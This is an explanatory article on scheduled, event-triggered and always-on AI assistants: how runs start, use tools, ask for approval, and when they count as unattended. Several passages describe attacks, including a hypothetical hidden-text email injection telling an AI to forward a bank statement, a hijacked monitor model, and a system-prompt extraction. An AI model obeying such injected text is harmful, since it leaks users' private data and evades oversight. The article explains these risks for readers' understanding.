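# Scheduled and proactive AI assistants: what changes when they run without a user present

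## Assistants that start work without being asked

A scheduled or proactive AI assistant is a chatbot that can start work without a new request from its user, even while the user is asleep. It may start at a set time, when something happens in another program (such as an email arriving), or when the software picks out a subject that might interest the user. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all added such features to their assistants between January 2025 and October 2026. The earliest sent reminders and a daily joke. By December 2026, the newest could go through a person's mail in the background, operate websites from a computer of their own, and pay for purchases the person had approved.

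### The parts of an assistant

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are each built on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In an ordinary chat, the model receives the user's message along with the earlier conversation and produces a reply. It does nothing between messages. Because a model has no clock and cannot start itself, an assistant that delivers a news summary at seven each morning needs a second, ordinary program that stores the user's instruction and sends it to the model at seven. A run is one such execution, from the trigger that starts it to the result it delivers.

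A model on its own can only write text, so developers give it tools. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query, the software around it runs the search and returns the results as text, and the model continues from there. It may repeat this loop dozens of times in a single run. An agent is an assistant that works towards a goal in this way. The most important tools for scheduled work are connected apps, which are outside services, such as a mailbox or a calendar, that the user has let the assistant read or change. The user signs in to the mailbox once and the connection stays open, so the assistant can read the mail during a run at three in the morning.

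Reading a mailbox doesn't change its contents, but a write action changes something outside the conversation, for example by sending a message, deleting a file, moving a meeting or buying a phone charger. Developers can enforce this distinction in software because they decide which tools a given run may use. Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, do some research without being asked. According to the OpenAI help page quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot in this mode can read the sources its user has permitted and save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly message other people, change content in connected apps or control a browser. The dot may still act on its findings later, subject to the checks that apply to its other actions.

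Developers often require a person's approval before an assistant takes a write action. An approval is a user's consent to one particular action, given just before it happens, as when ChatGPT drafts an email and waits for the user to press send. A standing permission is consent given in advance to a class of actions, after which the assistant no longer asks. Since 18 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), users have been able to choose whether ChatGPT asks every time it uses a connected app, only before it makes changes, or only before important changes. When the user is away, nobody can give an approval, so a run that reaches an action requiring consent stops and waits unless a standing permission covers it.

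The model receives both the user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and it has no sure way of telling them apart. Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that the assistant mistakes for instructions. For instance, a stranger might send an email with a line in white letters asking any AI that reads it to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. An assistant that can both read the mailbox and send mail could comply. In June 2026 OpenAI gave all signed-in users an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, which restricts access to the web and outside services so that there are fewer ways for injected text to leak private data. Users give up a lot by turning it on, because the restricted features include live browsing and agent mode.

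A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's or product's safety tests and safeguards. Developers mostly publish them for new models, and occasionally for products built on them. ChatGPT agent, a feature that operates a web browser for the user, has its own card. On the feature's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI refers readers to the card for the defences against prompt injection and advises users to avoid vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

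### 2025: reminders, then private data

The product history begins on 14 January 2025, when OpenAI released a trial version (beta) of ChatGPT Tasks, which let users schedule instructions for the assistant to carry out once or repeatedly. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gains Support for Reminders and Tasks* (2025) lists typical uses, such as a weekly news briefing, a daily 15-minute workout, a meal plan every evening and a birthday reminder. None of these requires the assistant to look at anything private beyond what the user has typed into the chat. To create tasks, users had to select a model called "4o with scheduled tasks". Only customers on the paid Plus, Pro and Team plans had access, with at most ten active tasks each, though OpenAI intended to open the feature to every account later.

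Google followed on 6 June 2025 with scheduled actions, which were also limited to paying subscribers and to ten actions. The first example in Citron (2025), *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app*, was a morning summary of the user's calendar and unread emails, so the feature involved private data from the start. To produce that summary, Gemini has to read the mailbox before the user is up, but it does not need to change anything there.

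Unlike the previous two features, which waited for an instruction, ChatGPT Pulse was proactive, meaning that the assistant itself chose what to work on or tell the user, without a specific request. OpenAI released it on 25 September 2025 to Pro subscribers on mobile. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the system went through the user's past chats, feedback and memory (the notes that ChatGPT keeps about a person) each night, researched whatever seemed relevant, and delivered the results the next day as illustrated cards. In an example from the feature's help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, somebody who had asked about an urban garden might receive research on tomato varieties. Users could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, both off by default, and the cards might then include a draft agenda for a meeting or restaurants for a coming trip.

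Pulse gave users something to read. OpenAI presented it as the simplest form of a larger plan, in which later systems would "research, plan, and take helpful actions for you". There was also a technical reason for Pulse not to take actions in 2025. *RBAC Settings Recommendations for ChatGPT Edu*, a settings guide from around December of that year, lists the outside services that ChatGPT could connect to on its education plan, including Gmail, Dropbox and Microsoft Teams. Most of these connections were read-only, so ChatGPT could retrieve information through them but not write anything back.

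### 2026: from briefings to agents

In early 2026, Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Both products could already create and edit files for their users, so scheduled tasks could make changes from the start.

On 17 June 2026 OpenAI overhauled ChatGPT's scheduler, adding a Scheduled page where users can see, pause, edit and delete their tasks. Some of these are monitoring tasks, which check the web or connected apps and notify the user only if they find a relevant change. The scheduler was then seventeen months old but still so little known that Bonifacic (2026), who covers AI for the technology site Engadget, admitted in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* that he had never thought of asking the chatbot to do something in the future.

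The same update ended Pulse, though Pro users kept it for another 14 days. OpenAI said it had learned from Pulse that proactive features are most useful when they are personal, action-oriented and steerable by the user. It had also seen "strong engagement" with scheduled tasks after placing them inside Pulse, and took this as a sign that people wanted one dedicated place for such work. It therefore planned to move proactive updates into scheduled tasks.

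This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI gave no usage figures to support it, or explained why Pulse was still a preview for Pro users after almost nine months. OpenAI had said at launch that Plus subscribers would get it next and that it eventually aimed to include everyone. Cost may have played a part, since researching for every user every night takes computing power whether or not anybody reads the cards, but OpenAI did not say so. As a replacement, OpenAI suggested that people who missed Pulse ask ChatGPT once for daily suggestions based on their past chats and emails. The user writes that instruction and sets its hour, but the assistant still chooses what to bring up, so a scheduled task with a vague enough instruction behaves much as Pulse did.

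On 25 August 2026 OpenAI added event-triggered tasks, which are stored instructions that start when something happens in a connected app. Before then, nearly all the work that assistants started without being asked had run on a schedule. According to OpenAI, Plus and Pro users could have ChatGPT Work, the agent it had introduced in July for longer jobs, respond to a new Gmail message, a message in a channel on the workplace chat service Slack, or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to shared code). OpenAI gave modest examples, such as summarising the email announcing that registration has opened, or drafting next steps after a client comments in Slack. However, the user does not control when such a task runs, and anyone who can send the user an email may be able to trigger one.

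That same day, OpenAI let ChatGPT Work use some websites where the user has signed in, for jobs such as booking an appointment at a motor vehicle office or filling out passport renewal forms. The user can leave while the agent works, and it asks for confirmation before a consequential step like a payment. A month later, OpenAI extended triggers beyond the original three services. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for 29 September describe automations that start from events in any supported plugin, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking assistants to other software.

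Google and Meta were moving in the same direction. Google released Gemini Spark in 2026, and Meta AI gained recurring tasks in August. Meta then released Muse, a personal agent that people use through WhatsApp, a browser or its own app. At about the same time, a startup called Instinct released a rival that works by text message. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* describes Instinct's assistants checking users into flights, finding tickets for sold-out concerts and arranging dinners with friends. The article's correspondent used one to add earnings calls to their own calendar as companies announced them.

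OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026. They are always-on agents, meaning assistants that wake repeatedly, keep memory between runs and decide whether to act. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. The dot then keeps working between conversations on its own cloud computer. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything", which seems at odds with the company's advice about ChatGPT agent and email. On 28 October, OpenAI began letting Pro users in the United States exchange text messages with their dots, and a dot could send the first message when it had an update that might be relevant.

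Anthropic announced its counterpart, Claude Duet, in October. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Duet sends a briefing each morning, watches the user's connected apps through the day and reports only what it judges to need a person's attention. It too has its own cloud computer and browser. It can also sort email, prepare payroll for review, route contracts for signature and pay for purchases with a virtual card. Anthropic designed it to ask permission before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. The app opened as a research preview aimed at professionals and small businesses, with a waiting list.

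### Who can use them

Almost all of these features first required a subscription, and the price has fallen faster for some than for others. ChatGPT's free accounts got scheduled tasks on 25 August 2026, nineteen months after paying customers did, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*. A free account can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day. Event-triggered tasks remained limited to Plus and Pro subscribers.

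Dots expanded faster, at least to the cheaper paid plans. Among individual subscribers, only those on Pro could have one at launch. Asked why, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needs a lot of computing power and that a small rollout would help the company and its users learn how people use it. Nine weeks later, on 2 December, OpenAI added dots to the Plus plan at no extra cost, crediting efficiency gains. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, gives that plan's price as $20 a month. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes more complex tasks than birthday reminders. For example, a dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request.

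The December expansion also brought dots to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which the September launch had excluded for Pro subscribers. Muse and Claude Duet were not yet available in Europe, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Assistent im Hintergrund* (2026). Muse was open to anyone in the United States or Canada, and more than 10 million people downloaded the app in a little over a month, according to Sensor Tower data cited by Hindustan Times. ChatGPT's mobile app had 3.7 million downloads in the same length of time after its release.

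Google has gone furthest in letting an assistant take write actions. By mid-November 2026 it was rolling out a free update in the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India, with some advanced features starting only in the United States. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* gives the example of a minivan overdue for a service. At the owner's request, Gemini phones two dealerships at once, waits on hold, chooses and books a time, and adds it to the owner's calendar. It can also complete purchases within a spending limit that the user sets. These jobs begin with a request, so they are not proactive in the way that Pulse was.

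## How a run works, from trigger to notification

OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who types "Let me know when my package is delivered." ChatGPT creates a monitoring task called Package Delivery Watch, which checks the user's Gmail every hour. The request didn't specify where to look or how often, so ChatGPT worked out both. The task then runs without further input until there is a delivery to report.

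### Storing the instruction

The model itself writes the stored task. *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks* (Willison, 2025) shows how this worked in the first release. The day after the launch, Willison persuaded ChatGPT to repeat its system prompt, the text OpenAI places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave and which tools it has. A model can make mistakes when repeating its system prompt, but this version is detailed and matches how the feature behaved.

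The system prompt describes a tool called "automations". To create a task, the model fills in a title, a prompt and a schedule. The prompt is a summary of the request, phrased as though the user were writing to the model. A reminder begins with "Tell me to...", and a request to keep an eye on something includes "...and notify me if so." The schedule uses iCalendar, the format in which calendar programs exchange appointments. For "every morning", the model writes

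`RRULE:FREQ=DAILY;BYHOUR=9;BYMINUTE=0;BYSECOND=0`

which an ordinary program can follow without any AI. For "in 15 minutes" it supplies an offset instead, and the software calculates the time.

Later runs therefore start from the model's paraphrase of what the user wanted. If the paraphrase is wrong, the mistake recurs at every run until somebody edits the task. The model also fills in details the user left out. OpenAI told it to guess a time if the user gave none and to choose a sensible frequency for conditional tasks, usually weekly but more often for urgent matters. OpenAI also told it not to claim success when the tool returned an error, for example because the user already had too many tasks. A false confirmation matters more here than in ordinary chat because a person who trusts a reminder that doesn't exist may find out only by missing the appointment.

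The user can catch a bad guess when the assistant confirms the task. In Android Authority's *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks*, a reporter who used the 2026 version for a week found that ChatGPT displayed a small tile with the task's name and frequency. The reporter moved a stock-price check from four o'clock to five by replying in the same chat. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* describes a more formal step, in which Claude proposes a name, a schedule and instructions, and the user then clicks "Schedule".

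Some stored instructions come from another user or from OpenAI. ChatGPT users can share a task through a link, which carries the instructions and schedule but none of the creator's data or app connections. A recipient who accepts the task gets a separate copy that works with their own accounts, which is a good reason to read the instructions first. OpenAI may also add a task. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT Finances can create a "Weekly finances update", and a user who doesn't want it has to pause or delete it.

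### Waking up

Between runs the model is idle, and a scheduler compares each task's scheduled time with the clock. The Claude desktop app does this every minute while it is open, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code. It then delays each task by a few minutes, always by the same amount for a given task, so that tasks set for nine o'clock don't all reach Anthropic's servers at once.

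In Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026), William Hu writes that an always-on agent spends most of its time asleep, and that "always on" describes only the user's experience. Each run takes place inside a session, the transcript of messages and tool calls. When the run ends, the agent saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep.

This is largely because of cost. In *Long-running agents*, Cloudflare, a company that hosts software for developers, gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time. Only about 100 are running at any moment, and on Cloudflare's system the sleeping ones use no computing power. Hu also credits cheaper models for the renewed interest in always-on agents in 2026. By his figures, moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78% on a benchmark of long coding jobs, but the saving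 on ordinary work was only 40%. He also points to newer models' better judgement about when to check in with the user, but that claim is harder to verify and comes from the company that sells the models.

Hu lists five components that developers build around the model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. An always-on agent may receive emails, alarms and messages from other programs at any time. In Hu's design, every source adds its events to the inbox, a durable list that is usually a database table, and a background program passes them from there to the agent. If events started the agent directly, two emails that arrived together could start competing runs, and a crash at the wrong moment could lose an event. A single daily reminder doesn't have these problems. The inbox also records the status of each event and can discard duplicates, which might otherwise cause the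 agent to answer the same email twice.

Timers also produce events, and the agent can sometimes set them itself. Amp's *Right on Schedule* describes how a user can ask a coding agent to check a long-running job every ten minutes and send a message if the job stalls. The agent creates the schedule and starts each check with the saved prompt.

To set up an event-triggered task in ChatGPT, the user describes the event and the desired response, then reviews three fields labelled Trigger, Condition and Prompt. A Gmail task can respond to every new message or only to those with a certain sender or subject. In Claude Code, one task can have several triggers. Anthropic's example is a code review that runs nightly, whenever a script calls it, and each time somebody proposes a change.

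### What the model receives

When a run starts, the software has to give the model something to respond to. Cloudflare's developer documentation, *Autonomous responses*, includes sample code that puts the incoming event in a message labelled as coming from the user and submits it to the model. The model then responds as it would if a person had typed the message. ChatGPT and Claude may label events differently. But if a developer copies this pattern for incoming email, a stranger's words will reach the model labelled as the user's, and the label won't help to recognise a prompt injection.

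Depending on the product, the model may receive context from earlier runs along with the saved instruction. Claude Code starts a fresh session for each scheduled run. ChatGPT continues in the chat where the user created the task, so results accumulate there. Android Authority's reporter used this for weekly French lessons. They did the exercises in the chat, and the second lesson concentrated on their mistakes in the first. Amp's agents start each run with their full history.

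A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, so keeping everything there eventually becomes impractical. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for developers who want to run agents on its servers, stores the complete log of a session outside the context window, and the model can retrieve earlier parts as needed, according to Anthropic's engineers. *「AIエージェント基盤の構築は色々大変」 Claude Managed Agentsはどう進化しているのか* (2026), from the Japanese trade site @IT, explains that each session begins with new context and loses what the agent has built up when it ends, unless the developer adds a memory store. This is a set of text files that might hold a user's preferences, a project's conventions or past mistakes.

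Anthropic has also built a separate scheduled process, called dreaming, to tidy these files. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, dreaming reviews past sessions for patterns, such as recurring mistakes, and rewrites the memory. Developers can let it make the changes automatically or review them first. With the automatic setting, the context for Tuesday's run may include text that a model wrote on Monday night and no person has read.

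Even a simple monitoring task needs a record of its previous run. Without one, Package Delivery Watch would find the same delivery email at two, three and four o'clock, and report it each time.

### Doing the work

The model now works through the task with its tools. For the parcel, this might mean searching the mailbox once and reading two or three messages. Other runs are much longer. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* suggests having Claude, at 2 a.m. every day, take the most important bug from a team's list, attempt a fix, and submit a draft for the programmers to review.

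*The Agentic Runtime*, by the newsletter writer aicentral, describes such a run on Anthropic's servers. When the trigger fires, Anthropic sets up a container (an isolated computing environment), loads the saved task and runs it to completion. If the container fails, the system can create another and continue from the session log. In Managed Agents, the keys to outside services stay in a separate vault, so code the model writes can't read them.

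Programmers have scheduled scripts for decades, and a conventional script usually stops when it meets an unexpected error. An agent tries another approach. If a web page has moved, for example, it can search for the new address. This makes agents more useful for untidy everyday jobs, but the same stored instruction may lead to different steps on different days. Developers limit the possible steps through permissions. According to Anthropic, users of the Claude apps can always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. A ChatGPT task that needs approval pauses until the user has dealt with the request.

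### Reporting the result, or staying silent

At the end of a run, the assistant usually has to reach a user who has closed the app. Cloudflare's *Push notifications* describes how this works in a web browser. While the user still has the tab open, the browser registers for notifications and gives the agent an address for them, which the agent saves. When the timer goes off after the user has closed the tab, the agent sends an encrypted message to that address through a push service, and a small background program in the browser displays it.

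ChatGPT users can choose push notifications, email or both. Another company may handle delivery. Willison's first reminder in January 2025 came through Mandrill, a commercial email service. Text messages from OpenAI's dots go through a provider called Linq, according to OpenAI's release notes.

A run of a monitoring task usually produces no message. Android Authority's reporter had ChatGPT watch a software project for critical security updates. It sent nothing for four days, then on the fifth sent an alert about a major patch, with a summary of the vulnerabilities and the installation steps. The reporter had assumed that the developers released nothing during those four days, but when asked, ChatGPT said there had been minor patches that didn't merit a notification.

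Staying silent was probably the right decision, and it is what the reporter had asked for. But a silent run can mean that nothing happened, that something happened and the model classified it as unimportant, or that the model missed it. The user can't tell which without asking or checking the source, whereas someone reading a poor news briefing can see that it is poor.

### In the cloud or on the user's computer

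ChatGPT's scheduled tasks run on OpenAI's servers, so the user's phone and laptop can both be off. Claude Code has cloud tasks, which run on Anthropic's servers, and local tasks, which run on the user's machine.

A local task runs only while the desktop app is open and the computer is awake. If the computer is asleep at the scheduled time, the app skips the run. When the computer wakes, the app starts one catch-up run for the most recent run missed in the past seven days, so a daily task that missed six days runs only once. Anthropic warns that a task set for 9 a.m. could therefore start at 11 p.m. It suggests adding a condition to the instructions, such as skipping the review if it is after 5 p.m., but this works only if the model checks the time and follows the instruction.

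Local and cloud tasks also have access to different things. A local task can use the files and programs on the computer. By default, it works directly in the user's folder, including on unfinished changes. A cloud task downloads a fresh copy of the code each time and has no access to the user's disk, but it can still reach outside services. In April 2026, Anthropic's documentation stated that a new cloud task included all the services the user had connected, unless the user removed some. Running a task in the cloud therefore protects the user's computer more than it protects connected services such as email. The same applies to OpenAI's dots. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* notes that their cloud computers keep their work separate from the user's machine.

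In Cowork, tasks now run in the cloud unless they need the user's computer, for example to work in a local folder the user has picked. On individual plans, Anthropic automatically moves scheduled tasks created on a user's computer to the cloud. This makes tasks more reliable, but closing the laptop no longer stops them.

### How many runs, and how many a person could read

OpenAI limits the number of active tasks by plan. Plus subscribers could have ten when the feature launched in January 2025 and can now have five. On most paid plans, each task can run up to once an hour, which gives the following daily maximums.

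| ChatGPT plan | Active tasks | Most frequent schedule | Most scheduled runs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 3 | Daily | 3 |
| Plus | 5 | Hourly | 120 |
| Business, Edu | 10 | Hourly | 240 |
| Pro, Enterprise | 15 | Hourly | 360 |

Event-triggered tasks have a separate limit of 30 runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks. The daily limit is 24 times the hourly one, so it never takes effect first. ChatGPT may group several events into one run, so 720 runs could cover more than 720 emails. If an event-triggered task takes one of a Pro user's fifteen task slots, the other fourteen tasks can still run hourly, for up to 14 × 24 + 720 = 1,056 runs a day.

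Nobody could keep up with that many results. At one minute per result, a Plus account's 120 runs would take two hours a day to read, a Pro account's 360 would take six, and the 720 event-triggered runs would take twelve. A minute is enough only for a short alert. The morning briefing that Android Authority's reporter requested had ten news stories of two paragraphs each. At 60 words a paragraph and 240 words a minute, it takes five minutes to read, so 360 of them would take thirty hours. A person who sleeps eight hours a day is also away for a third of all hourly runs.

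These are upper limits, and most people probably stay far below them, since few want fifteen briefings an hour. The tasks worth running hourly are mostly monitoring tasks, which are meant to spare the user from reading. If the parcel takes four days to arrive, Package Delivery Watch runs about 96 times and sends one message. The user never looks at the other 95 or so runs, each of which had access to the mailbox. The number of notifications may therefore stay manageable, but it is a poor measure of how much work the assistant is doing.

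The limits are looser on the user's own computer. The form for creating a local Claude Code task allows at most one run an hour, but a user can ask Claude in a chat to run a task every 30 minutes. Another Claude Code feature, /loop, repeats an instruction while a session stays open. In April 2026 its minimum interval was one minute, which allows up to 1,440 runs a day.

### Pausing, ending and checking

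ChatGPT and Claude both let users pause a task and resume it later. ChatGPT may also pause inactive tasks automatically, though OpenAI doesn't define inactivity. This is probably to avoid using computing power on results that nobody opens. Deleting or archiving a task's chat also pauses the task, but the chat remains if a user deletes only the task.

A task can also stop automatically. ChatGPT users can give a recurring task an end date, and a monitoring task can stop once a defined condition is met, such as a parcel arriving. A one-time reminder in Claude Code turns off after it runs. Without an end date or a condition, a task continues until a user or the company pauses it, even if it no longer serves a purpose.

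Claude Code users can open a history of every run, including skipped ones. The entry for a skipped run gives the reason, such as the computer being asleep or the previous run not having finished. Users can open a completed run to see the whole session and review the changes Claude made. The session is more informative than the final message alone, particularly when Claude tried several approaches before one worked.

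ChatGPT's Scheduled page shows the schedules and results of tasks. Companies on the Enterprise plan can also retrieve scheduled tasks through an interface OpenAI provides for compliance checks. Individuals have no equivalent, and their ChatGPT data exports leave out scheduled tasks. For dots, the app shows whether work is in progress, scheduled or completed. Resetting a dot deletes its conversations, saved memories and scheduled tasks, according to Search Engine Journal.

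## What counts as unattended

Suppose ChatGPT drafts a reply to a client while its user is asleep. The client receives nothing until the user has read the draft and pressed send. Another user is awake at their desk and has given ChatGPT standing permission to send email. While they work in a different window, it answers a client, and they may never read the answer.

An unattended run is one in which no person sees what the assistant produces before it takes effect. A person's presence at the screen is a poor test, because a run at three in the morning can be attended if the assistant holds its output until someone has seen it, and a run during office hours can be unattended if the output takes effect before anyone looks.

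An output takes effect when ignoring it no longer prevents its consequences. A draft, for example, has no consequences until somebody sends it. The person who sees an output before it takes effect may be a colleague, as when Claude attempts a bug fix overnight and submits it for a team of programmers to review. A client who receives an email doesn't count, because the email has already taken effect by the time the client sees it.

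A run is still unattended when a second AI monitors the first. In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggest such monitors because users may not have time to read an agent's activity logs. They warn that a prompt injection that hijacks the agent could also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text, and then nobody would hear of the incident.

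A run can also be partly attended. If an assistant archives twenty newsletters under a standing permission and drafts one reply for its user to check, only the archiving is unattended.

### Five questions in one word

In everyday use, "unattended" can mean that no person started the run, that no person chose what it did, that nobody could watch, that nobody had to consent before it took effect, or that nobody saw the result afterwards. These conditions vary independently, as the table shows for the main kinds of feature.

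| Feature | Who starts the run | Who chooses the work | Who could watch | Who must consent to a change | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task | The scheduler, at a time the user set | The user, in the stored instruction | Usually nobody | The user, unless a standing permission covers it | The user |
| Monitoring task | The scheduler | The user names the subject; the assistant judges what is relevant | Usually nobody | The user, with the same exception | The user, but only after a relevant change |
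| Event-triggered task | Whoever causes the event, possibly a stranger | The user writes the instruction; the event supplies the material | Usually nobody | The user, with the same exception | The user |
| Proactive feature (Pulse) | OpenAI's nightly schedule | The assistant, guided by chats, memory and feedback | Usually nobody | Nobody, since Pulse only produced reading matter | The user, if they opened it that day |
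| Always-on agent (dots) | A timer, an event or the agent itself | The agent, within a goal the user gave it | The user, through the app | The user, for anything beyond what they have allowed | The user, for what the agent reports or they look up |

The features differ most in who starts a run and who chooses its work. Consent varies much less, because it depends mainly on the permissions a user has set for each connected app. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the "Always ask" setting covers reading an app's information as well as changing it, so a mailbox summary scheduled for 7 a.m. would presumably wait for the user's approval before reading any messages. To have the summary ready by breakfast without approving it that morning, the user has to let ChatGPT read their mail without asking.

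The user and the assistant often both help choose the work. Pulse users could request subjects for the next day and rate the cards they received, but the assistant made the final selection. Results can also disappear before anyone sees them. OpenAI deleted each day's Pulse cards after one day unless the user had saved or responded to them.

### What the autonomy scales measure

Engineers ranked automation by degree long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. More recent work adapts the idea to AI agents, but the definitions measure different things, and a daily briefing ranks differently under each.

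Shavit and colleagues prefer to describe AI systems by their degree of "agenticness" rather than draw a sharp line between agents and other systems. Agenticness has four components: how difficult and varied a system's goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can reach its goals with little human intervention. They give no formula for combining the four. A daily briefing would rate high on the last component, because nobody helps with it, and low on the first, because summarising a calendar and some email is easy. Overall, it is probably less agentic than an assistant that builds a company's budget with an accountant present.

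In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrate each with the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request.
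- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The two divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent does most of the work and asks about preferences and direction.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, and hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
- At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other way to intervene.

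Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on an agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it works through many calculations in the background without supervision. A daily briefing is similar and belongs near the top of their autonomy scale.

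A ChatGPT task could be level 4 or level 5, depending on which part of the paper one applies. The description of level 4 fits best, because a task can stop for approval and its user can edit the instructions between runs. However, Feng and colleagues also propose a test in which an evaluator first runs the agent with no help and assigns it to level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate, which a competent morning briefing would do.

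*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one whose lowest level, "restricted autonomy", covers a system that can perform a single automated task. A daily briefing would go there, but it can also be near the top of Feng's scale, which measures the user's role rather than the range of tasks.

None of these scales was designed to identify unattended runs. Feng's comes closest, but its levels describe the user involvement a developer has designed for, and the user may not be available to provide it. For example, a level 3 agent is designed to consult its user, but the level doesn't specify whether the agent will wait or guess and carry on if it runs while the user is asleep.

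The difference matters when companies use autonomy to decide how much control an agent needs. The ARC framework, which sorts companies' own agents by risk, adopts Feng's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. If autonomy were the only criterion, a daily weather briefing would need stricter controls than an agent that edits the payroll alongside a clerk, so a sensible assessment also considers what each agent can change.

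Developers' definitions are looser. Anthropic describes always-on agents as proactive and able to take actions "without direct supervision", and Shavit and colleagues also use "direct supervision" to define agenticness. Supervision could mean watching a run, approving its actions or reading the log the next day, and a person may do one of these without the others.

### Hard cases

When a user asks for a long research report, sees the assistant start and leaves the desk, the work proceeds much as it would in a scheduled run, even though it began with an ordinary request. With many products, the user could have stayed to watch. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, also let people interrupt or redirect it partway through a job. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a job that Spark is doing in the user's own browser may move to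 a browser on a remote computer if the user shuts down their device.

The report is attended, because it has no effect until somebody reads it. The browsing is less clear-cut. Google notes that Spark may share a user's name, contact details or files with the websites it visits, and this would happen before the user returns. If Spark also booked a hotel at the end of the job under a standing permission, the booking would be unattended even though the user had started the run by hand.

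A scheduled run that pauses to ask for approval on its user's phone is attended, provided that the user can see what they are approving. They were absent when the run began and saw none of the work, but the action waits until they have reviewed it. A request to "send the reply to Marie" that didn't include the reply would get their consent without showing them the output. Shavit and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty with approvals, and add that people who have to approve many actions quickly can't consider each one properly. An hourly task that asked once per run would send 24 requests a day.

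Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money only after its user approves has similar risks to one that needs no approval, if approving takes a single tap. This seems too strong for a user who reads the requests and sometimes refuses, but it is right about one who always taps yes. Approval also covers only the steps that come after it. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that somebody shuts down after it has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting. A run that pauses for approval at the same point also leaves three guests uninvited, and the first two may reply before the user answers the request.

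A monitoring run counts as unattended even if it changes nothing and sends nothing. An assistant that checks hourly and stays silent for a month has decided about 720 times that its user didn't need to be told anything. Each decision takes effect at once, because the user carries on as though nothing had happened and has no message to question.

One remedy in the white paper is to have agents "time out" periodically until a person has reviewed and reauthorised them. ChatGPT's practice of pausing inactive tasks may have a similar effect, but a user who overlooks the pause will still receive no alerts and won't know that this is because the task has stopped checking.

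Users may never have requested the "Weekly finances update" task. People in the United States can connect bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that passes financial data to apps, and ask about their spending or portfolio. Since October 2026 this has included people on free accounts. Connecting an account may also create the weekly task. OpenAI explains this on its help page for scheduled tasks, under the question "Why did I receive a Weekly finances update I did not create?" It says existing users may receive a one-time notification when it adds the task to their account.

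Both of the main definitions of "user" fit this case poorly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and Shavit and colleagues as whoever initiates the system and gives it its goals. Read literally, both would make OpenAI the user of the weekly update and the account holder only its audience. The account holder did agree to let ChatGPT read the data, but letting it answer questions about a bank account isn't the same as asking for a weekly report. Pulse separated the two more clearly, since it could read a connected Gmail account in the background only after the user had switched on a separate setting, "Allow proactive activity".

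Even so, the weekly update is attended. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the assistant can't move money, pay bills, make trades or change account settings. The run ends in a text that the user can read, doubt or ignore. The objection to the update concerns privacy and unwanted messages, and would be the same if OpenAI sent it only when the user was at the screen.

An ordinary email filter is the most awkward case, because it meets almost every test. A user writes a rule that moves all mail from one shop to a folder. The rule runs and takes effect as soon as a message arrives, with nobody watching or approving it. The user may not open the folder for months. Filters have worked like this for decades without causing much alarm.

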